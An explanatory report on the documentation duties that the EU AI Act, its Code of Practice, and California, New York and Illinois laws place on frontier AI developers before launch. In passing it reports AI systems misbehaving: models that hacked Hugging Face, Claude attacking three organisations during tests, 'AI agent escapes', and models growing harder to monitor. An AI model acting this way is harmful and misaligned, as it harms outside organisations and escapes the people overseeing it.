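# Legal documentation duties before frontier AI model launches

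## What happens between training a model and launching it, and which laws apply?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts as a file of billions of numbers that computers adjust step by step using an enormous body of text, images and code. This main training run lasts weeks or months, and developers measure its size in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The resulting model can continue a text but is hardly a product. The pre-release interval is the time from the end of that run to the day when people outside the company can first use the model. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it lasted about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023.

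Developers in Europe and the United States used to decide largely for themselves what to document between training a model and launching it. The European Union has required specific documents since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Whether this paperwork delays a launch depends on what else the company is doing before then.

### The work of the interval

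After the main training run, the developer trains the model further. Staff show it examples of good answers (fine-tuning), then let it attempt tasks while a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). This stage used to be small compared with the main run, but it no longer has to be. California's SB 53 covers a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so it becomes a frontier model after the main run but before release.

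Further training produces a series of snapshots, and the company picks one as the release candidate, the version it intends to launch if the tests succeed. Tests on earlier snapshots are useful but provisional, since the company won't launch those versions. If a candidate fails and engineers retrain it, they have a new candidate and must judge which of the old results still hold.

The tests are of two broad kinds. Capability tests measure what the model can do, both in fields such as coding and mathematics and in dangerous ones such as biological weapons and hacking. Safety tests measure how it behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests, whether users can trick it out of refusing, and whether it deceives the people who supervise it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the EU's model rules, lists a wide range of methods. Future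 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, names question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies with human participants. An automated question set can run overnight, but a study of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help takes time, because participants must be recruited and supervised. Developers that want such a study have to start early, often on a version of the model that precedes the final candidate.

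The developer bases its safeguards on the results. It may train the model to refuse more requests, add filters, monitor its use, or give access in phases. Under the Code, the company identifies risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. Signatories have to finish this process before the model enters the market.

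Meanwhile, other employees set prices, build the interface, write developer documentation, secure enough computing capacity to serve customers, and negotiate terms with the cloud companies that will resell the model. Very little of this product work interests safety regulators, but it can easily determine the launch date.

The last step is the system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards that developers publish at launch. Developers can draft most of it while tests run, but the final numbers have to match the final candidate, so the card tends to be finished late. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, when no statute in Europe or the United States required one. Major developers had also begun publishing frameworks, the standing documents on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. California's SB 53 opens with a finding that they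 had made this an industry practice voluntarily, but that reporting was still not consistent or sufficient across all companies. Under SB 53, a developer that puts the required information into its system card has complied, and New York and Illinois copied that rule.

The EU ties its pre-launch duties to "placing on the market", which means the first time a provider makes a model available in the Union. The state laws tie theirs to "deploying", which broadly means making the model available to a third party, though giving a candidate model to an outside laboratory for evaluation does not count.

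### Keep, publish, file, wait

A legal duty about a document can take four forms, which affect the launch schedule very differently. The company may have to write and keep the document, and hand it over if an official asks. It may have to publish it. It may have to file it with an authority without being asked. Or it may need clearance, which means filing the document and delaying the launch until the authority agrees.

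The EU relies mainly on developers keeping documentation and filing it with regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories of the Code prepare documentation for each general-purpose model before it enters the EU market, store it for ten years, and supply it on request to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and to companies that build on the model. The Code only recommends publishing it. For systemic-risk models, which face the strictest duties, signatories also file a confidential Model Report with the AI Office before release. Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act.

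California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, but launches don't depend on this filing.

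New York and Illinois adopted the publishing duty and added a filing requirement. In both states "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. In New York's version, reprinted in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer gives its names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons, and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The section has no approval step. One statement covers all of a company's models and must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the reported facts change or a model changes owner. A developer that registers in December 2026 would normally have nothing further to file under Section 1428 before a launch the next spring.

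None of the four laws makes a developer wait for clearance. The closest equivalents are conditions that developers apply to themselves. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists failure to do so among the violations that the attorney general can take to court. If a company writes that it will not deploy a certain kind of model until a particular safeguard is ready, it has set a condition for its own launch, and New York will be able to seek a penalty if the company ignores it. A vaguer framework constrains the company less, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vaguely.

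### The four laws in December 2026

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing one core regulatory template, and whole paragraphs of the statutes match word for word. The EU's AI Act has a different origin and a lower threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
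| Date in force | Model duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Threshold | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Who is covered | Providers placing general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Frontier developers, and large frontier developers more heavily | As in California, for models with a New York connection | As in California |
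| Main pre-launch document | Model documentation; under the Code also a Model Report for systemic-risk models | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Authority | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
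| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |

The EU gives providers of models released before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now its duties mainly affect new releases. California's law has been in effect for almost a year, and in July National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) described the law's publication duties as already in effect.

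New York took longer to settle its text. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the negotiated final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (National Law Review, 2026). How the state will treat a company that fails to register is less clear. A spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments-industry news site.

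Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026 (on the 6th according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), on the 7th according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). It is the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the publication and framework rules, and no launch has to wait for the audit. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework starts in 2028, but the transparency report, which summarises assessments made under that framework, has no such delay. In practice this should affect few large developers, because California already requires them to have a framework.

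The EU's computing threshold in the table is a tenth of the states', so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations faces the EU's strictest duties but none in California, at least under these laws. The EU's fines can also be much larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU €300 million, or 3% of its turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could count as a large developer, a state fine of $1 million for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's sales. New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois act, set the same daily sum. New York's section on violations covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report, but that section sets no fine if they don't. The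 fines alone would be unlikely to persuade a big company to hold back a launch in the three states, though few would want an attorney general's lawsuit over a missing safety report.

### When a duty delays a launch

Project planners use the term critical path for the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Lengthening a task on the chain moves the date, and lengthening one outside it only uses up slack. For legal duties the idea fits in one line:

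added delay = max(0, date the legal work is done − date everything else is done)

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes its main training run on 1 March and would be ready to launch on 20 April, with tests, safeguards and servers in place. Its lawyers and safety staff finish the required documents on 14 April, six days earlier, so the formula returns zero. The law has not delayed the launch, even though several people worked on the documents for a month. If the documents slip to 24 April, the delay is four days. If different people can write several documents at the same time, only the last completion date matters. With four documents expected to be finished on 9, 10, 12 and 14 April, that date is 14 April. One system card can satisfy all three states, so the company may need fewer than four documents.

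It is hard to decide what belongs in "everything else", which has to mean the date on which the company would have been ready without the law. Outsiders can see only the actual launch date. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons belong in "everything else" if the developer would have run them anyway, but they are legal work if it started testing because of the law. California's finding about voluntary practice suggests that the major developers would have done a good part of the work anyway, but it doesn't specify how much, and it concerns frameworks more than tests.

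Careless use of the formula can also hide a delay when the same people run the safety tests and write the Model Report. Suppose the writing takes them away from testing for a week, so the tests finish a week late, on the day the documents are ready. The formula then shows no delay, even though the writing delayed the tests. Late changes to the model cause the opposite error, making documentation seem to cause more delay than it did. If engineers find a fault on 18 April and retrain the candidate, the tests and the documents both have to be updated, and the fault causes most of the delay.

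Under a clearance requirement, the earliest legal launch date would be the filing date plus however long the authority took to review the filing. The developer could not shorten that review by hiring more people, and it could not file very early if the authority wanted results for the final candidate model.

A documentation duty can change what a company writes, when it writes it or who reads it, and the launch can still happen on 20 April. In California, a company that used to publish its system card three weeks after launch must now have it online on launch day, which it can do by starting three weeks earlier. Large developers there must also state how far outside evaluators took part, which a voluntary card could leave out. The Model Report gives the AI Office a confidential account of a model's risks before the public can use the model, whereas previously a regulator might have read about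 them in the system card on the same day as everyone else.

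## What must be documented before a model enters the EU market?

The AI Act lists what providers must document and which risks they must control. The Code of Practice turns part of that list into a Model Report, which the Act never mentions and which signatories file with the AI Office. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but no fixed format for meeting them.

### Four documents for every general-purpose model

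*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

The technical documentation is for regulators. Annex XI of the Act sets its minimum contents: what the model is for, its architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), how the provider trained and tested it, where the data came from, and its evaluation results. As the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide, the provider also records the number of training operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask for it. Most of the entries describe training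 that is already over, so staff can write everything except the evaluation results while testing continues.

A firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model needs information about that model, partly because the firm may have its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the provider must tell such a firm, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules, licence, maximum input and output sizes, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It also lists the architecture and number of parameters, which developers of closed models often keep secret. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size when it launched the model in 2023. Article 53 protects trade secrets in this document, so a customer may not learn much about a model's architecture or size.

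Under EU law, authors and publishers can forbid companies to mine their works for data, and the provider needs a copyright policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories of the Code also promise safeguards against models that reproduce protected works, a ban on infringing uses in their terms, and a contact point for complaints. The Act doesn't require a provider to publish the policy. A company has to respect opt-outs when it collects the text, months before it has a model, so a policy written in the week before launch comes too late to keep opted-out works out of the dataset.

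The training-content summary is the only one of the four that the public has a right to see. Providers fill in a template that the Commission issued in July 2025 and publish the result by the time of launch. They describe the main kinds of source (public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data) and name the web domains they took the most text from, generally the top 10% by volume. An author can use the summary to learn that the company scraped a certain newspaper heavily, but not whether a particular article was in the training data.

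Article 53 waives the documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on usage. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. The waiver doesn't apply to systemic-risk models.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before launch. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities. The appointment requires a contract, and the same representative can serve for every later model.

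### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

Under *Article 52* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Notification can be due before the model meets the threshold because developers allocate computing capacity well in advance and can know the total before training ends, according to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints.

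Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace over 90 days. Its two weeks to notify probably begin when it reserves the chips, perhaps before the run starts, because it already knows the planned total. If they instead began when the run passed 10^25 on day 30, the notification would be due on day 44. On either reading, the notification comes long before the launch and seems unlikely to delay it.

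The provider may argue in its notification that the model, despite its size, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments not well enough supported, it rejects them and the strict duties apply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require the provider to postpone the launch in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models it classes as systemic-risk, so outsiders can see which models face the strictest duties.

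Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first enters the market. The Commission's list of large-scale dangers includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, and violations of fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

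Regulators automatically receive very little of this documentation before launch. Annex XI has an additional part for systemic-risk models, covering evaluation strategies, results and adversarial testing, but authorities see it only on request, like the rest of the file. The routine filing comes from the Code.

| Document | Legal basis | Who sees it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready at launch, then kept current |
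| Information for companies that build on the model | Article 53, Annex XII | Those companies | Ready at launch, then kept current |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 | The company itself; the Commission can ask about it | In place at launch, and in practice before data collection |
| Training-content summary | Article 53 | The public | By launch |
| Systemic-risk notification | Article 52 | The Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will |
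| Serious-incident report | Article 55 | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay after the incident |
| Safety and security framework | Code of Practice | AI Office, unredacted | Before launch |
| Model Report | Code of Practice | AI Office | Normally by launch |

The Code sets more exact deadlines for the framework and the Model Report, and those deadlines, more than anything in the Act, determine how early the writing must start.

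### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report describes what happened when a signatory applied its framework to one model. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divides the report's contents among several numbered measures.

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, how it differs from earlier models, and which versions people will be able to use. The company also provides a specification of how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*,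 a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as existing examples. Officials can use the specification to check whether the company intended a particular behaviour, such as giving detailed advice on lock-picking.

Under Measure 7.2, the company justifies going ahead by explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how much safety margin it left. It names the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For example, a company might write that its reasoning depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and would fail if users found a reliable way around the filter. The company also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

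Measure 7.3, which covers the risk assessment, requires most of the documentation. The company reports how it identified and analysed the risks, what it assumed, how large it estimates each risk to be, and how the safeguards change the estimate. It gives the results of every evaluation that bears on these risks, with the tasks, the scoring method and the steps it took to draw out the model's full ability. Those steps matter because poor prompting alone can make a model score badly on a dangerous task. For each relevant evaluation, the company also encloses at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also describes its safeguards and security measures, including their limits.

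Five random samples per evaluation would very likely catch a badly broken test but would probably miss a smaller error. If a technical fault spoiled half of the answers in one test, the chance that the five samples include at least one spoiled answer is about 97%. If it spoiled 10% of them, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 40 relevant evaluations, the AI Office would receive at least 200 samples, which an official could read in a few days. The AI Office can ask for more, and it would probably need to in any case it took seriously.

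Measure 7.4 adds reports from independent evaluators who tested the model and outside specialists who reviewed its security. A company that used no external evaluator has to justify that by showing either that the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the full process, or that it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, states the rule more firmly. She told journalists in Lisbon that external testing of very capable models "é uma obrigação do AI Act" (is an obligation under the Act), according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute her reading, though doing so over a flagship model would be risky.

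Finally, under Measure 7.5, the company reports anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. For example, it might have found a cheaper way to make models more capable, which competitors will soon copy, or its model might reason in a way people can no longer follow, which would weaken a common method of supervision. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about, among other things, reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

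Signatories publish a summary of this confidential report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public mostly depends on the system card.

### Who decides that the risks are acceptable?

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it may have to restrict access to the model or hold it back. The signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and gives its reasons in the Model Report. The AI Office reads those reasons but doesn't have to agree with them before the launch.

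The signatory also sets its own risk tiers, the criteria for acceptance and the safeguards required at each tier. For example, a company might decide that a model needs extra safeguards before release if novices using it complete 20% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. It subtracts 5 percentage points for measurement error, which makes the limit 15%. A model that scores 17% fails. The company adds a filter, tests again and gets 9%, so the launch can go ahead. The company chose the simulation, the 20% threshold and the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the limit would have been 18% and the model would have passed without the filter.

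A developer can't adjust its risk tiers entirely in private. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a changelog explaining the changes in each new version of the framework, and the AI Office receives the unredacted text. Signatories must also estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. An official who sees a tier raised shortly before a launch would have good reason to ask why.

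Critics regard this as the weak point of the system. In a November letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Virkkunen seems to expect companies to hold themselves back. In an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. She also saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead firms to sell products they had not tested enough, which is hard to reconcile with letting them certify themselves.

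The case for leaving the decision with developers is mostly practical. They have the model, the test equipment and the specialists, while the AI Office has around 125 staff for all its work, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October 2026 AFP report in The New Indian Express. If the AI Office had to approve each finding, a staff shortage could delay every large model. Under the present rule, the Commission can still challenge a finding later, and the written justification gives it specific claims to dispute.

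### Signing, refusing and signing in part

The Code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security in separate chapters. The first two concern Article 53 and every general-purpose model, while the safety chapter concerns Article 55 and the few companies with systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, and the two are easy to confuse.)

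A signatory can point to the Code when the Commission asks how it complies, which the Commission says will mean less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signing does not give immunity, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently, which gives them some influence over how its vaguer phrases are interpreted.

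xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Meta is not a signatory. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign because he thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer is a signatory either, though some offer models in Europe.

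Article 53 requires a company that hasn't signed the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information, since the AI Office would know less about them. In practice, the Code therefore affects what even companies that reject it have to document. A non-signatory can skip the standard Model Report and the Code's fixed dates, but it has to design and defend a substitute without being sure beforehand that the Commission will accept it.

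A provider would also find it somewhat difficult to change its position for each model. The safety commitments apply to the company's framework as a whole, and writing a new framework for each launch would be unlikely to save time. This may explain why a company such as xAI would accept the safety chapter, which overlaps with work that large developers already did, but not the copyright chapter.

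### Older models and the year without enforcement

Companies have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025, so they don't have to reconstruct years of records at once. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that can't undo past data collection doesn't have to retrain an old model. If it can't recover details of the training data without disproportionate effort, it can say so in its summary and explain why.

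During the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties against model providers. The Future of Life Institute describes that year as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, remembers supervision during that period as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

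### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take increasingly strict measures. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, then require corrective steps or restrict the model's availability in the EU. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled, a spokesperson said in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Companies that build on a model can start the process with a complaint to the AI Office, according to Mondaq's legal note *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The note adds that ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly can bring the same maximum fine as breaking the main duties.

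The Commission took the first step within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that the Commission had sent its first formal requests that week. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv had already reported them.

The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Its other requests concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published the training-content summary or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv counted more than 30 recipients of the copyright letters alone, but in October Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies questioned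 on safety and about 20 on copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). Her figures suggest that the total for both groups was about 30.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission issues another request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine. The Commission enclosed guidance with the safety letters on how external evaluation should work. This guidance may matter more for future launches than the companies' answers, because developers can apply it in their next round of tests.

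In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents they had disclosed over the summer. OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's questions on 14 October. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Virkkunen told ECO that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et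 Anthropic après les piratages*.

The Commission has been slower to test models itself. According to etailment, it is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. But it took months to be able to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express. The Commission's power to evaluate models is less useful if another government can block its access to them.

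On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would depend on the quality of the companies' assessments, so complete paperwork on launch day would be a poor defence.

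## How much time do the deadlines in the EU Code of Practice take?

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice contains more than a dozen time limits, but only one requires a gap between finishing a document and launching a model. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model enters the EU market. It can submit the Model Report on launch day, or up to three weeks later under one exception. Testing usually takes longer than either document, but the Code gives only an example of how long it should last, which is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

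Samwald and colleagues spread these limits over the whole chapter. The table puts them roughly in the order in which a company meets them.

| When | What the company does | Fixed or example |
|---|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch | Approves its framework | Fixed |
| Within five business days of approving the framework or a new version | Gives it to the AI Office | Fixed |
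| For 20 business days, early on | Keeps a public call for outside evaluators open | Example |
| For at least 20 business days | Lets evaluators prepare, run and analyse their tests | Example |
| Before launch | Completes the full risk assessment | Fixed |
| By launch | Gives the AI Office the Model Report | Fixed, but up to 15 business days late with an interim report |
| Within five business days of approving an updated Model Report | Gives it to the AI Office | Fixed |
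| At least every six months | Updates the Model Report for its most capable models | Fixed, with exceptions |
| Every 12 months after a launch, or sooner if it has reason for doubt | Reviews its framework | Fixed |
| 2 to 15 days after learning of its model's involvement | Reports a serious incident | Fixed, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Every four weeks during an incident, and within 60 days of resolving it | Sends follow-up reports, then a final one | Fixed |
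| For at most 30 business days | May delay outside evaluators from publishing what they find after launch | Fixed, with exceptions |
| Within six months | Replaces a "safe reference model" that has lost that status | Fixed |
| At least every six months | Checks who has access to unreleased model parameters | Fixed, unless it uses an equivalent safeguard |
| For five and ten years | Keeps incident records and model documentation | Fixed |

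The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines, like most in the lower half of the table, don't affect when a model can launch.

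### Approving the framework

The framework has two deadlines, and the earlier one applies. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, the developer notifies the Commission by day 44, and its framework is due on day 72, 18 days before training ends. If the developer notifies the Commission when it reserves the chips, the framework is due even earlier. Either way, the deadline doesn't shorten the pre-release interval. A company that already has an approved framework only has to keep it up to date.

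The two-week rule can delay the launch of a newcomer that crosses the threshold late. For example, a company with no framework might use 8 × 10^24 operations in its main training run, then extend reinforcement learning because it is going well. Three weeks before the planned launch, the company realises that the total will pass 10^25. If it needs three weeks to write and approve a framework, it must then wait another two weeks, so it launches two weeks late.

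A company that approves its framework exactly two weeks before launch can take five business days to send it to the AI Office, which leaves the office one week to read it.

The Code is less clear about what happens when a company changes an existing framework. The two-week rule refers to "the Framework", and only the five-business-day limit mentions updates. A company that rewrites its risk tiers ten days before a launch could argue that it had approved the original on time, and the AI Office might receive the new version only about three days before the launch.

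### Twenty business days of testing

The 20 business days cover designing or adapting a test, fixing its faults, running it and analysing the results. Staff can do much of this before the release candidate exists. A team that wrote a hacking test for the company's last model may need only a few days to adapt it, and can try it out on an early version of the new one. A company could therefore give its evaluators 20 days in total but only eight or ten with the final candidate. The Code considers 20 days appropriate for "most" risks, so a company could also argue that a particular risk is an exception.

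The number of teams matters at least as much. Every signatory has to assess at least four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. If each assessment takes 20 business days, four teams working in parallel can finish in four weeks, while a single team needs 16. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. Most companies in that group can afford parallel teams. The chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and some of those would come from companies with far fewer evaluators.

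Signatories don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They have to run lighter tests at points they choose during development, and they can also start the full evaluations on a late snapshot of the model. Whether those results still hold depends on how the model was changed afterwards. If engineers spent the last two weeks training it on programming tasks, an earlier result on its hacking ability would be hard to defend, but one on its biological knowledge would probably be fine.

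Safeguard tests are the hardest to do early, because a company can't finish them until the safeguards themselves are finished. It has to check whether the safeguards survive deliberate attacks, including attempts to trick the model into answering or to train its refusals away. It can measure dangerous abilities earlier, on a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and the Code requires it to give evaluators such a version where appropriate. A sensible schedule therefore tests abilities first and leaves the last days for safeguards.

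The Model Report must describe the resources that evaluators received, so the AI Office can find out how much time a company actually allowed, but the public normally can't.

### Finding outside evaluators

The Code normally requires outside evaluators. A company that goes without them because it found nobody qualified must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. Outside evaluators must also get adequate time, on the same scale as internal teams.

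A company needs to know very little about a model to look for evaluators, so it can open its call while the model is still training. It can also go back to evaluators it used before. In either case, the search adds no time at the end. If the company waits until the candidate is final, it needs four weeks for the call and four for the tests, plus the time it takes to agree a contract. That total of at least eight weeks is longer than anything else in the chapter.

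A company that fails to find an evaluator may also lose time, because it must treat the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In the power-grid example, a margin of 5 points put the limit at 15%. A company without outside testers might use a margin of 8 points, which lowers the limit to 12%. A model that scores 13% would then need more safeguards and another round of assessment, which could easily take longer than the search for an evaluator.

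### Models that count as similarly safe

Many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model that a company already sells. A company can skip outside evaluation for these if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

The reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have entered the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. Second, the company must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes for the company's own models. Third, the company must have no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

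The company then compares the two models:

- It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm that differ materially from those of the reference model, and must not foresee any.
- It runs light-weight but state-of-the-art benchmarks, on which the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. It may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
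- It checks for known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

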